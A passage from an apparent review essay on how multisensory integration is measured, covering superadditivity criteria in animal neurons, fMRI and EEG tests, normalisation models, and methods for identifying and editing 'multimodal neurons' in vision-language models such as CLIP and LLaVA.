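The results from anaesthetised cats held up poorly when Populin and Yin tested awake ones in 2002. They trained four cats, with their heads held still, to look toward lights and sounds for food. The cats looked at the stimulus in one task and, to control eye position, kept their eyes on a central light in the other while the stimulus appeared elsewhere. Populin and Yin recorded from 98 cells, 35 of which contributed to both rows of this table.

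| Task | Cells | Below the larger single response | Between that and the sum | Above the sum | Average difference from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the stimulus | 80 | 30 | 36 | 14 | −19% |
| Keep looking at a central light | 52 | 20 | 19 | 13 | −10% |

The average was significantly below the sum of the single responses in the first task, but the difference was not quite significant in the second. Populin and Yin saw none of the very large enhancements that earlier papers had illustrated, some of which were several times that sum.

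Comparing 42 of 48 cells with 14 of 80 exaggerates the disagreement, because Alvarado's count is based on the maximum criterion and Populin and Yin's on the sum. But the results still differ when both are compared with the larger single response. The response to the pair fell below it in about 9% of Alvarado's tests and in 30 of 80 cells (38%) in the trained cats. Statistical significance isn't considered in either figure, and the first is a share of tests while the second is a share of cells, but the gap is large.

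Stanford and Stein replied in 2007 that how often superadditivity occurs depends on stimulus strength, so a laboratory that uses effective stimuli should expect additive responses and shouldn't conclude from them that the cells don't integrate. In *Superadditivity*, a 2006 conference abstract, Stanford had already remarked on how heavily the field had emphasised responses above the sum. The 2007 argument fits the anaesthetised data well. Populin and Yin mostly used sounds about 20 decibels above each cell's threshold, well outside the narrow range where superadditivity is common.

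But they had anticipated the objection. In 12 cells they dimmed the light until it had almost no effect, and delayed the sound by 30, 50 or 100 milliseconds so that the two bursts of firing would overlap. They still found no large enhancement. In one cell the response was 24% below the sum with no delay and 13% below it with the best delay. Across the 12 cells, the average response did not differ significantly from the sum at any delay.

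That is a small sample, and Populin and Yin tested weak sounds less thoroughly than weak lights. They mention a second sound level in only two of the 12 cells, so they may seldom have paired a weak light with a weak sound, the combination that works best in anaesthetised cats. But stimulus strength doesn't explain why so many cells fell below their best single response, because stronger stimuli mostly led to addition in Stanford's and Alvarado's recordings.

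The way Populin and Yin measured the responses may account for part of the 19% shortfall. They describe counting spikes in a 200-millisecond window and don't mention subtracting spontaneous firing. For cells like those of Smyre and colleagues, which fired spontaneously about 1.9 times a second, not subtracting it would make an additive response appear roughly 5% below the sum. That is too little to explain the whole shortfall, unless the cells in awake animals fired much more at rest.

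The central light in the second task is another complication, because it meant that the "sound alone" condition already included a visual stimulus. Populin and Yin found that many cells responded much less to a sound while the cat was looking at a light, and in one example the initial burst of spikes fell by about half. But the first task had no such light, and the average there was further below the sum, so the light can't be the main reason for the result.

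Populin and Yin suggest that the anaesthetic may also have changed how the earlier cats' cells responded, perhaps by upsetting the balance between excitation and inhibition. But they point to a 1998 report of strong enhancement in awake cats that had no task, though that report showed results from only two cells.

A larger study of awake mice partly supports both sides. Ito, Si and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear visuoauditory integration in the mouse superior colliculus*, recorded 1,281 neurons from eight mice on a treadmill while varying the position and strength of lights and sounds across 168 combinations. They fitted a model to 403 cells that responded to light, or to sound after the first 20 milliseconds. At the combination with the largest interaction, 70 of these cells (17%) were significantly above the sum and 53 (13%) were significantly below it.

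Superadditivity evidently occurs in awake animals, at least in mice. But only a minority of cells showed it, and only when the sound was weak and came from roughly the same direction as the light. One cell's response to the light and sound together exceeded the sum of its separate responses when the sound was 20 or 30 decibels, and fell below it at 40 and 50. The strength of the light mattered much less. A model in which the interaction depended on the sound fitted the data far better than one in which it depended on the light. If cats are similar, dimming the light was the less useful half of Populin and Yin's test. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, since the species, tasks and analyses all differ.

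Outside the colliculus, responses below the sum seem to be common. *Multisensory Interactions Influence Neuronal Spike Train Dynamics in the Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2016) found that neurons fired less when visual information accompanied the sense of limb position. It cites several other cortical studies that found substantial suppression, and concludes that superadditivity is less common than researchers first believed.

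### From single cells to brain scans

Researchers can't usually put electrodes into healthy people, so they have tried to apply the same tests to brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels and tracks the blood oxygen in each, which rises where neurons are active. Each voxel's signal combines the activity of all the neurons in it. According to Stevenson and colleagues, even with the best scanners used on people, each voxel contains tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons.

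Because a voxel pools the responses of many cells, it can pass the maximum criterion even if none of them receives input from both senses. If half the cells respond only to light and half only to sound, a light and a sound together activate both halves, so the voxel responds more to the pair than to either stimulus alone. Physiologists use the term areal convergence when two inputs reach the same area but not the same cells.

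The additive criterion deals with this case, because two separate groups of cells would produce exactly the sum. A voxel whose response exceeds the sum must contain something more than these two groups, provided that the blood signal adds linearly. Stevenson and colleagues consider that roughly true if the response is not close to its floor or ceiling.

A voxel can fail the test even if many of its cells integrate the two senses. In a hypothetical voxel of 1,000 cells, 900 respond to only one sense and fire 10 spikes to it. The other 100 fire 5 spikes to a light and 5 to a sound. When the light and sound occur together, half of these 100 cells fire 15 spikes and half fire 5.

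| Cells in the voxel | Spikes to light | Spikes to sound | Spikes to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 visual | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 450 auditory | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 50 superadditive | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| 50 subadditive | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The total for the pair equals the sum of the totals for the single stimuli, although 100 of the cells fired more or less than the sum of their own responses to the single stimuli. If all 100 had been superadditive, the total would have been 10,500. That 5% excess would be easy to miss in a noisy signal, even though each of those cells would have fired 50% more than its own sum.

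In *On the use of superadditivity as a metric for characterizing multisensory integration*, Laurienti, Perrault and colleagues (2005) write that researchers had adopted superadditivity as a strict test for imaging because population responses are so hard to interpret, but that single neurons show it only under some conditions. They advise caution in drawing conclusions about multisensory integration from imaging results.

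In the same year, Beauchamp compared the additive criterion with more lenient ones on fMRI data. According to Stevenson and colleagues, he found established multisensory regions with the maximum criterion but missed them with the additive one. The mean criterion is even more lenient and requires only that the response to the pair exceed the average of the two single responses. A purely visual voxel that responds with 10 to a light, 0 to a sound and 10 to both can pass, because its response to the pair is twice the average.

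Beauchamp's comparison shows that the additive criterion misses regions that other evidence marks as multisensory. It doesn't show that the maximum criterion is reliable, because that criterion would also have accepted a region with only areal convergence. Most fMRI studies still use the maximum criterion. Stevenson and colleagues call this a conceptual dilemma, because the additive criterion could rule out separate populations but voxels hardly ever pass it. An early study, in 2001, reported superadditivity, but later studies rarely found it. Experimenters who used very weak stimuli found it more often, as single-cell recordings would suggest.

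One alternative relies on neurons responding less to repeated stimuli. The experimenter repeats a sound until the response declines and then presents the matching visual stimulus. If the response is still lower than to a new stimulus, some cells probably respond to both the sound and the matching visual stimulus. This avoids the problem of mixed cell types, but it detects only convergence.

### Electrodes on the scalp

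Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the scalp. Electrical fields add, so the sum of the responses to each sense alone is the natural benchmark for two groups of cells that work independently. But the recordings also contain activity unrelated to the senses, such as preparation to press a button. Like a neuron's spontaneous firing, this activity makes the combined response look subadditive unless the experimenter removes it, even if the sensory responses add perfectly.

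Experimenters can reduce the problem by including trials with no stimulus and subtracting them from every condition. They can also ignore everything later than about 200 milliseconds, when most of the non-sensory activity begins, at the cost of missing any later interaction. A third option is to present every stimulus at two strengths and ask whether

AV(strong) − AV(weak) = [A(strong) − A(weak)] + [V(strong) − V(weak)]

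Any activity that is the same at both strengths cancels within each pair of terms. A difference between the two sides is evidence of an interaction, but the experiment needs twice as many conditions.

*Can you feel what I am saying?*, a 2026 study of speech and touch, shows how the two usual criteria tend to give different results. People listened to one speaker among several while a device on the skin vibrated in time with the speech. The researchers measured how closely activity in the auditory cortex followed the rhythm of the syllables. It followed more closely with sound and vibration together than with either alone, so the result passed the maximum criterion. Because areal convergence could explain this, they then compared the combined score with the sum of the two single scores. The difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The study therefore found no good evidence that the responses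 exceed the sum, though this doesn't show that they add.

### Superadditive decoding from additive voltages

A population of neurons could also integrate two senses by changing its pattern of activity without changing the average. Buhmann, Robinson and colleagues looked for this in EEG recordings from 41 people (*Inverted encoding of neural responses to audiovisual stimuli reveals super-additive multisensory enhancement*, 2026). Participants saw a flash, heard a tone or received both, from one of five positions between left and right. Each person received 2,400 presentations of each kind. The average voltage for flash and tone together did not differ significantly from the sum of the averages for each alone.

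The team then trained a decoder, a statistical model that estimates a stimulus's position from the pattern of voltages across electrodes. They trained it on 90% of the data and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this until they had tested every trial. They scored it with d′, which measures how well it told left from right and is zero at chance. Between about 160 and 220 milliseconds after the stimulus, the decoder scored higher on flash and tone together than they had predicted from its scores on each alone, which they call superadditive.

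The word has a different meaning here. The team's prediction was

d′(AV) = √(d′(A)² + d′(V)²)

which is the best score obtainable from two independent sources of information. If the decoder scores 0.10 on flashes and 0.10 on tones, the prediction is 0.14, and anything reliably higher counts as superadditive. The ordinary sum would be 0.20.

A brain recording could exceed that prediction even if each cell responded to only one sense and their signals added. Suppose that moving a flash from left to right shifts the voltage at an electrode by 1 unit, that moving a tone does the same, and that unrelated brain activity makes the voltage vary by 10 units. The d′ for each alone is 0.10. When the flash and tone move together, the shifts add up to 2 units, but the unrelated variation is still 10 because both signals share the same background activity. The combined d′ is 0.20, well above the predicted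 0.14.

Buhmann and colleagues also built a second benchmark by joining the recordings from flash trials and tone trials and decoding them together. Actual performance exceeded this benchmark too, from about 150 to 250 milliseconds. But the joined recordings contain two separate samples of background activity, so the benchmark has the same weakness. How much this matters depends on whether flashes and tones from the same side produce similar patterns. The most informative electrodes were over the back of the head for flashes and over the sides for tones, so the patterns may overlap only modestly.

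The participants made small eye movements toward the stimulus, which could produce such an overlap. When the team excluded every trial with an eye movement larger than about 1.9 degrees, the superadditive effect was no longer significant after correction for the many time points tested. They think eye movements are an unlikely explanation, because the eyes didn't follow combined stimuli more closely than single ones, and because position could be decoded less than half as well from electrodes near the eyes as from those further back. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because under simple addition the eyes wouldn't need to move more for combined stimuli, as long as the patterns for flashes and tones overlapped.

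## Does passing the tests show that a neuron integrates its inputs?

Passing the tests does not by itself show that a neuron integrates its inputs. A neuron can pass the maximum criterion by following whichever of its two inputs is stronger on each trial, without combining them. The tests can also miss neurons that do integrate, because a neuron that combines its inputs by adding or averaging them fails one or more of the usual tests.

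### Following the stronger input

Suppose a light makes a cell fire 4 spikes on half of the trials and 8 on the other half, for an average of 6, and a sound does the same. When the light and sound come together, the cell fires as many spikes as the stronger input would have produced alone. If the inputs vary independently, both are weak on only a quarter of the trials, so the cell fires 8 spikes on the other three quarters and averages 7. Its enhancement index is 17%, and with enough trials the difference between 7 and 6 will be significant in a t-test.

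The size of this effect, called probability summation, depends on how the two inputs vary together. If the light's input is weak exactly when the sound's is strong, the cell fires 8 spikes every time and the index is 33%. If the inputs rise and fall together, the cell still averages 6 spikes and there is no enhancement.

Psychologists knew this problem from reaction times. People press a button sooner for a light and a sound together than for either alone, but two separate processes racing to trigger the button would also produce faster responses on average. Jeff Miller proposed a test for whether a race is enough. For every time t, a race requires that

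P(response to both by t) ≤ P(response to light by t) + P(response to sound by t)

If people exceed this limit at any t, a race alone cannot explain their responses. Colonius and Diederich applied the idea to spike counts in 2017.

The responses to the light alone and to the sound alone are recorded on different trials, so nobody knows how the two would vary together. Colonius and Diederich therefore assume the case most favorable to probability summation, in which large responses to one stimulus always occur with small responses to the other. They don't claim that neurons work this way, though a cell with limited capacity to process two senses at once might behave almost like this.

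The calculation pairs the lowest light count with the highest sound count, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on, then averages the larger count from each pair. No other pairing gives a higher average. In the cat neuron from the worked example, the 20 light counts range from 3 to 14 and the sound counts from 4 to 8. The first pair is 3 and 8, which gives 8, and the last is 14 and 4, which gives 14. The sound count is larger in only six pairs, where it exceeds the light count by 16 spikes in total. This raises the average from 8.05 for the light alone to 8.85. Independent inputs would give about 8.5.

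The stricter index replaces the larger single response with this highest average, M:

stricter index = 100 × (AV − M) / M

For this neuron, which averaged 19.15 spikes in response to the pair, the index falls from 138% to 116%, or from 161% to 115% with spontaneous firing subtracted. Colonius and Diederich write that the neuron might no longer count as multisensory, depending on the criterion. That seems unlikely, because its response to the pair is still about eight standard errors above the benchmark.

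The benchmark assumes context independence, which means that the light drives the cell in the same way whether or not a sound is present. If a sound rouses a drowsy animal and strengthens all its visual responses, a cell that only follows the stronger input could exceed the benchmark.

### Which labels are in doubt

Probability summation matters most when the responses to each stimulus alone are about equally strong. Colonius and Diederich illustrate this with spike counts that follow a Poisson distribution. Suppose a cell averages 26 spikes to a light and 30 to a light and a sound together. If the sound alone averages 5 spikes, the usual index and the stricter one are both 15.4%. If the sound alone also averages 26, the usual index is still 15.4%, but the stricter one is −0.2%, so the cell could produce the whole enhancement by following the stronger input on each trial.

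This problem doesn't affect modulatory cells. A modulatory cell doesn't respond to the second stimulus alone, so if it only followed the stronger input, adding the second stimulus wouldn't change its response to the first. The two indexes are therefore identical for these cells. Superadditive cells are also unaffected, because the larger of two counts can't exceed their sum. The doubt applies to bimodal cells whose response to the pair lies between the larger single response and the sum of the two single responses.

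Probability summation can also look like inverse effectiveness, in which proportional enhancement shrinks as the stimuli get stronger. Suppose a cell doesn't combine its two inputs but follows whichever is stronger on each trial. If the inputs are independent, Poisson and equally strong, the cell's average response is roughly 28% higher than with one input alone when each input averages 4 spikes, but only 11% higher when each averages 25.

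Colonius and Diederich applied their stricter index to the 84 blocks of collicular recordings mentioned earlier. They could use only the 27 blocks in which the neuron spiked to each stimulus alone. They resampled each of these blocks 10,000 times and found the stricter index significantly lower than the usual one in 23 of the 27. After they subtracted spontaneous firing, 19 blocks remained, and the stricter index was significantly lower in 18 of them.

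We can't tell from these figures how many cells would lose their label. The stricter index can never be higher than the usual one, so a difference between them is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The label depends on whether the response to the pair is significantly above the benchmark, which Colonius and Diederich don't report for the 27 blocks. They show that cells may lose their label, but leave the number to a larger study. A cell that did lose its label might still integrate its inputs, since we would only know that a simpler explanation also fits.

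Colonius and Diederich (2025), in *Measuring Multisensory Integration in Reaction Time*, propose a measure that uses the whole distribution of responses and not just the average. It relies on relative entropy, which measures how poorly one distribution q approximates another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

They calculate the relative entropy, D, from the combined distribution to each single-modality distribution and take the smaller value. In one example, the combined and single-modality distributions have the same mean, 148, but very different shapes. An index based on means gives zero, while relative entropy gives 2.7.

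They define the measure for reaction times, offer only theoretical examples and suggest extending it to spike counts. That extension would need care, because the formula gives an infinite value if the pair ever produces a count that the single stimulus never did. This would happen with the cat neuron, whose counts reached 31 for the pair but only 14 for the light. The basic version also doesn't exclude probability summation, because a neuron that only follows the stronger input would change the distribution too. To exclude it, they compare the combined distribution with the one a race model would predict.

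### Adding as the best way to integrate

Under the additive criterion, a response equal to the sum of the responses to each input alone is uninteresting, but theorists who study how a brain should combine uncertain signals came to nearly the opposite view.

Suppose an animal has to locate something that it both sees and hears. Its visual estimate of the position, s_V, varies with a standard deviation of σ_V, and its auditory estimate, s_A, with σ_A. If the errors are independent, the most precise unbiased estimate is a weighted average:

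s_AV = (w_V s_V + w_A s_A) / (w_V + w_A), where w = 1/σ²

If vision is accurate to 2 degrees and hearing to 4, vision gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is accurate to about 1.8 degrees. People often come close to this prediction. In the EEG study by Buhmann and colleagues, participants located a flash and click presented together more precisely than either alone, and their precision didn't differ significantly from the prediction.

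To apply the formula, a brain seems to need a running estimate of how reliable each sense is. Ma and Pouget (2008), in *Linking neurons to behavior in multisensory perception*, review a theory that avoids this requirement. In the simplest case, each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean f_i(s) that depends on the position s. The logarithm of the probability of the observed counts r_i is then

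Σ r_i log f_i(s)

plus terms that don't affect which position fits best, provided that the cells' average responses add up to about the same total at every position. Independent evidence from two senses combines by adding these logarithms. If the visual and auditory cells have matching preferences, the result is

Σ (r_i^V + r_i^A) log f_i(s)

A layer of cells that adds the two sets of spikes therefore loses no information about the position. A clear view produces more spikes than a foggy one, so the more reliable sense automatically has more influence on the sum. The theory also covers correlated cells and a broader family of "Poisson-like" variability, though the sum may then need fixed weights.

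The theory predicts that cells involved in optimal integration will be additive, or subadditive if inhibition subtracts a constant to keep them from saturating. Ma and Pouget note that most multisensory cells in the cat's colliculus fit this description and that superadditive cells are a minority. This is only weak support for the theory, because plain addition is also expected from a cell with two inputs and no special purpose. Ma and Pouget acknowledge that nobody had yet done the decisive experiment, which would record from many cells at once while an animal combined two cues optimally.

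The closest evidence at the time came from monkeys judging their own direction of movement. *Multisensory integration* (Angelaki, Gu and DeAngelis, 2009) describes how the monkeys reported whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead, using a moving visual scene, the inner ear's sense of motion, or both. When they had both cues rather than one, the smallest difference in heading they could reliably detect fell by about 30%. The formula above predicts a 29% drop for two equally reliable cues.

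The team also recorded from a region of the monkeys' visual cortex called MSTd, whose cells respond to both kinds of motion. In cells that preferred the same heading for both senses, combining the senses improved precision about as much as it did in the monkeys' own judgments. These cells were subadditive, so a test for superadditivity would have missed them, even though they could account for the monkeys' near-optimal behavior. Angelaki and colleagues conclude that superadditivity is not a general hallmark of multisensory integration.

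### When adding is not enough

The case for addition depends on the task. Ma and Pouget's theory assumes that a stimulus is present and that the animal only has to estimate its properties. They say that detecting a faint stimulus might require something nonlinear.

*Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks* (Ghosh et al., 2024) presents a task of roughly that kind, and *Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time* (Anil, Goodman and Ghosh, 2025) describes and extends it. A predator has to decide whether its prey is moving left or right. At each moment the prey is either hiding, so that both sensory channels carry only noise, or giving off signals about its direction, and the predator doesn't know which. In each channel the predator observes "left", "right" or a neutral reading, and it accumulates evidence over many moments.

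If the prey always gave off signals, the two channels would be independent sources of evidence and adding them would be optimal. But the prey sometimes hides, so a reading in one channel affects how likely it is that the prey is giving off signals, and therefore how much weight to give the other channel. The best strategy has to assign a value to each combination of readings. With three possible readings per channel, that requires nine values, whereas a linear strategy needs only three per channel.

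The settings in Anil and colleagues' experiments show how the values change. The prey gives off signals 4% of the time. When it does, each channel shows the correct direction with probability 0.45, the wrong one with probability 0.01 and a neutral reading otherwise. When the prey is hiding, "left" and "right" each have probability 0.335. If the moments are independent, a calculation from these numbers gives the following evidence for rightward motion, as logarithms of the odds:

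| Readings in the two channels | Evidence if the channels simply add | Correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.106 | 0.072 |
| Right, neutral | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0 |

Two "right" readings together count for about a third less than the sum of their separate values. A "right" reading paired with a neutral one counts for considerably more than a "right" reading alone, because the neutral reading, though it gives no direction, is more common when the prey is giving off signals than when it is hiding. So the optimal strategy is subadditive for the first combination and superadditive for the second.

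Anil and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear fusion strategies on simulated trials. Both did better with two channels than with one, and nonlinear fusion did better than linear. They note that nonlinear fusion's advantage would be substantially larger if the prey gave off signals less often. They then grouped the signals into bursts, so that evidence at one moment also affected the value of evidence at the next. A strategy that combined both channels over two or three moments had less than a tenth as many parameters as a recurrent neural network and performed about as well, even though the network carries information forward from all earlier moments.

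This result is about algorithms and doesn't come from recordings of neurons. It shows that adding is not always the best way to integrate inputs, but it doesn't show that animals use the nonlinear strategy or that single cells would carry it out.

Recordings from mice suggest a use for nonlinear responses. Bianchini, Razafindrahaba and colleagues (2025), in *Functional specialisation of multisensory temporal integration in the mouse superior colliculus*, recorded 5,360 neurons in 24 awake animals and varied the delay between a flash and a noise. This delay carries information about distance, because sound travels more slowly than light. When the flash and noise were simultaneous, most cells added their responses to the two stimuli, and only 8.9% fired at least 50% more than the sum. At each cell's preferred delay, the share was 33%. Some of that rise is a selection effect, because the team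 defined the preferred delay as the one with the highest peak response. But they also found that nonlinear integration made it easier to decode the delay from the population's activity.

### Averaging

A cell that averages its inputs can fail even the more lenient test. If it fires 10 spikes to a light and 4 to a touch, any weighted average of the two lies between 4 and 10, so the cell cannot show enhancement.

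In *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination*, Billock, Dougherty and colleagues (2026) looked for such cells in earlier recordings from cortex. Among cells that responded to each of two senses, the response to both together fell between the responses to each alone in 35 of 279 visual-tactile cells in ferrets, 14 of 68 auditory-tactile cells in ferrets and 7 of 49 audiovisual cells in cats. Most physiologists would call such a cell depressed if its response to both senses is significantly below the larger single response. The stricter rule for inhibition requires a response below the smaller one. Under that rule, the cell would be neither enhanced nor inhibited, so it would get no multisensory label.

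The team compared two kinds of average. One weights each response by its reliability, as in the formula for locating an event. The other, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed in 1926 for combining the two eyes, weights each response by its own size:

R = (R₁² + R₂²) / (R₁ + R₂)

For the cell with 10 and 4 spikes, that gives 8.3. Schrödinger's formula fitted the firing rates better in all three groups, though only slightly in the cats. The correlation between its predictions and those of the reliability-weighted average ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, so Billock and colleagues suggest that it could serve as an easy approximation.

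But any response between two others is, by definition, some weighted average of them. A cell that followed the light on half of the trials and the touch on the other half would average 7 spikes without combining the two, much as probability summation produces enhancement without integration. The variability of the responses also gives some reason to doubt that the cells weight their inputs by reliability. Such weighting should make the combined response less variable than either single response, but only 16 of the 56 cells had a combined variance no larger than the smaller of the single variances.

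### Dividing by the activity of other cells

Enhancement, depression, addition and averaging may all come from one mechanism. Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, propose that each cell first adds its two inputs:

E = d₁I₁ + d₂I₂

I₁ and I₂ are the inputs from the two senses, and d₁ and d₂ are fixed weights that differ from cell to cell. The cell then raises the sum to a power n and divides by a constant plus the average activity of all N cells in the population:

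R = Eⁿ / (αⁿ + (1/N) Σ Eⱼⁿ)

This division is called divisive normalisation, and physiologists had already used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to several patterns at once. The constant α sets how strong the stimuli must be before the division has much effect.

In the simplest case, every cell is alike, both weights are 1, α is 1 and n is 2. The table shows what happens as two equally effective stimuli get stronger.

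| Input from each stimulus | Response to one | Response to both | Enhancement index | Response to both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 288% | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 150% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 8% | 0.54 |

When inputs are weak, the constant dominates the denominator, so the response is roughly proportional to the square of the input. Adding a second, equal stimulus doubles the input and quadruples the response, which is then twice the sum of the responses to each stimulus alone. When inputs are strong, the population's activity dominates the denominator and grows as fast as the numerator, so the second stimulus adds almost nothing. The division therefore produces inverse effectiveness. Superadditivity comes from the exponent n, since with n = 1 the same cell would be additive for weak stimuli and never superadditive.

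In this model, the two senses only add, so superadditivity comes from the step between a cell's total input and its firing rate. With spontaneous firing subtracted, the cat neuron from the worked example averaged 6.16 spikes to the light and 5.24 to the sound. Ohshiro and colleagues used an exponent of 1.5 to simulate data from the cat colliculus. If this neuron simply added its inputs and raised the total to that power, with no division, it would fire 16.1 spikes to the two together, close to the 16.08 it actually fired. A match in one cell could easily be luck, but it shows that a large excess over the sum doesn't require the senses to interact before they are added.

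The model also explains why a weak second input can lower a response. Suppose that half the population receives only light and half only sound, with the constants as before and an input of 3 from each stimulus. Another cell has a weight of 1 for light and 0.2 for sound. It responds with 1.64 to the light, 0.07 to the sound and 1.30 to both. The sound excites this cell slightly but excites its neighbours much more, so the increase in division outweighs the small increase in excitation. Ohshiro and colleagues regard this as the model's most distinctive prediction, because in the rival models they examined, a second input suppresses the response only when it no longer excites the cell by itself. In 2011 they had only preliminary recordings to support it.

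If the cell's weight for sound is zero, its response to light and sound together falls to 0.90. A physiologist would find that sound alone evokes no response but that adding it to a light significantly changes the response, and would label the cell modulatory. Yet the sum this cell computes includes no auditory signal. The population has integrated the senses, and the cell meets the strict definition because of its neighbours.

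Normalisation can also account for a puzzle in the monkey recordings. A weighted sum of the responses to each sense alone fitted the MSTd cells well, but the weight on vision fell when the experimenters degraded the visual scene. The theory of optimal addition needs only fixed weights. In the normalisation model, the fitted weights change even though the model's own weights, d₁ and d₂, stay fixed, because a weaker visual stimulus contributes less to the activity that divides every response. Ohshiro and colleagues note that other models with saturating responses could produce the same effect, and that the role of normalisation in optimal integration was still unclear.

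Another reason for caution about the two-lights control is that the model reproduces the difference Alvarado and colleagues found without any operation reserved for combining senses. In the model, each sense's signal is compressed, for example by a square root, before it reaches the cell, and the cell squares its total input. Two weak lights in the same place double the light but raise the input by only 41%, so the response doubles. A light and a sound are compressed in separate channels, so together they double the input and the response quadruples.

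### Size, computation and function

The tests support different kinds of claim, and only some of them are about integration inside the cell.

| Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The response to both differs from the larger single response | The second stimulus changes the size of the response | Following one input on each trial, or the activity of neighbouring cells |
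| The response to both exceeds the stricter benchmark | The cell does more than follow the stronger input | A general rise in excitability |
| The response to both differs from the sum | The cell's output is not the sum of its separate outputs | Inputs that only add, followed by an exponent or a division |
| The response to both equals the sum | The outputs add on average | Optimal integration, or two inputs with no particular purpose |

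The maximum criterion tests the size of a response. The stricter index and the additive criterion give some evidence about the neuron's computation, mainly by ruling out particular rules for combining inputs. To identify the rule, an experimenter has to vary the strength of both stimuli and compare several models, as Ito and colleagues did in mice.

None of the four results establishes a cell's function. To do that, a researcher has to measure how well the cell's firing distinguishes one stimulus from another, and whether the animal's behavior depends on that firing. In MSTd, Angelaki and colleagues found cells that preferred opposite headings for the two senses, such as leftward for vision and rightward for the inner ear. These cells responded to both senses, but generally distinguished headings less well when the two cues agreed, because one cue raised their firing while the other lowered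 it. When a cell with matching preferences fired more than usual, the monkey was more likely to choose that cell's preferred direction, but the firing of cells with opposite preferences showed no such relationship to the monkey's choices.

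## How do researchers identify multimodal neurons in vision-language models now?

Researchers usually call a unit multimodal if it is active on both images and words for the same thing, or if its activity on an image makes a related word more likely in the model's output. None of the main methods makes the comparison a physiologist would, which requires measuring one unit's activation for an image alone, text alone, and both together.

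### Where the name came from

Goh and colleagues (2021) introduced the label "multimodal neuron" in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP. They applied it to units they found in CLIP's image encoder that responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. They took the idea from "concept cells" in the human brain, which fire in response to many pictures of one person and to that person's written name. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), a paper on models that process sound, credits them with coining the term for such units.

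Concept cells are remarkable because very different pictures make the same cell fire. This doesn't show that two senses drive the cell, since a photograph and a written name both arrive through the eyes. CLIP's image encoder likewise receives only pixels, so its units are unisensory by the tests used on neurons in the colliculus, no matter how many formats they recognise.

An experimenter could still show such a unit a photograph, a written word, and both in one picture. That would be a within-modal control, like Alvarado's two bars of light. Goh and colleagues came close to the combined condition when they attached written labels to objects, which could make CLIP classify an object as whatever its label named. The picture and the word evidently influence the same decision, but the mistake doesn't show how any single unit combines them.

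### Units that make a word more likely

Later researchers looked for multimodal neurons in the language model instead of the image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an unusual VLM whose image encoder, BEIT, was trained only on images and whose language model, GPT-J, was trained only on text. A single layer of weights connected the two, turning each of 196 image patches into a vector that GPT-J could take as input.

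They scored each unit by

g = Z × ∂y/∂Z

where Z is the unit's value at an image patch and y is the model's raw score for the next word of the caption. The derivative is the rate at which y rises as Z rises. If a unit has a value of 2, and raising it by 1 would add 0.3 to the score for "horse", then g is 0.6. That is roughly how much the score for "horse" would fall if the unit were silent.

For each image, the team took the 100 units with the highest g for the first noun in the caption. They then found the ten words that each unit's output weights boost most, and kept a unit if at least seven of its ten were English words of three letters or more. About half of the units met this test. One example, a unit in layer 14 of GPT-J, is active on patches that show horses and boosts words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

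To check that these units matter, the team switched off up to 6,400 of the top-scoring ones, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total. The probability of the noun fell by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random units in the same layers barely changed it. Since g already estimates the effect of removing a unit, the experiment mainly confirms that the estimate is good.

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler score on two other VLMs, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The score is a unit's activation at the last token before the model writes a noun, multiplied by the weight that connects the unit's output directly to that noun. The paper counts the highest-scoring units across all layers as multimodal neurons.

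The two scores can select different units. For a photograph of a church in snow, their top three units in LLaVA did not overlap. Pan's best unit favours "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", while the best unit under Schwettmann's score favours fragments such as "igung" and "nomin". Pan and colleagues cite this as evidence for their method, and across 1,000 images the words that their units favour were closer in meaning to the noun. But their score includes the weight from the unit to the noun, so it almost had to pick units that favour the noun.

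The scores also differ in that Schwettmann's includes a unit's effects through later layers, whereas Pan's counts only its direct effect on the output. This may help explain why Schwettmann and colleagues found most of their units in layers 5 to 10 of 28, while Pan and colleagues found most of theirs in the higher layers, although the two teams also used different models.

Pan and colleagues then altered the units' output weights. In one example, adding random noise to the top five units for "tree" turned LLaVA's caption into gibberish, while adding noise to five random units left it unchanged. A more careful edit replaced one word with another, changing the white cat in a caption to a white monkey. After they changed "bird" to "cat" using one photograph, LLaVA also wrote "cat" for a bird in a second photograph, and its caption for a river with no birds stayed the same.

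These edits are good evidence that the units help to write the word, but much weaker evidence that they handle two modalities. A unit that promotes "cat" whenever the model is about to write "cat" would pass this test, and it might promote the word even in a conversation with no picture. Pan and colleagues have separate evidence that their units respond to images, at least in LLaVA, where the units were most active on the patches showing the object.

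In both studies, the text used to classify a unit as "multimodal" is the model's output. If a cell responds only to light and helps to turn the eyes, a physiologist would call it visuomotor, not multisensory. The horse unit might also respond to the word "horse" in a question, but neither team tested text without an image.

### Units that are active on image tokens and text tokens

Xu and colleagues labelled units by their activations on the input tokens, which is closer to what a physiologist does. Their 23,000 samples are photographs with detailed descriptions, from LLaVA's own training data. For each of the 352,256 units in LLaVA 1.5, they kept the 50 samples that produced the highest activations and sorted them by counting tokens:

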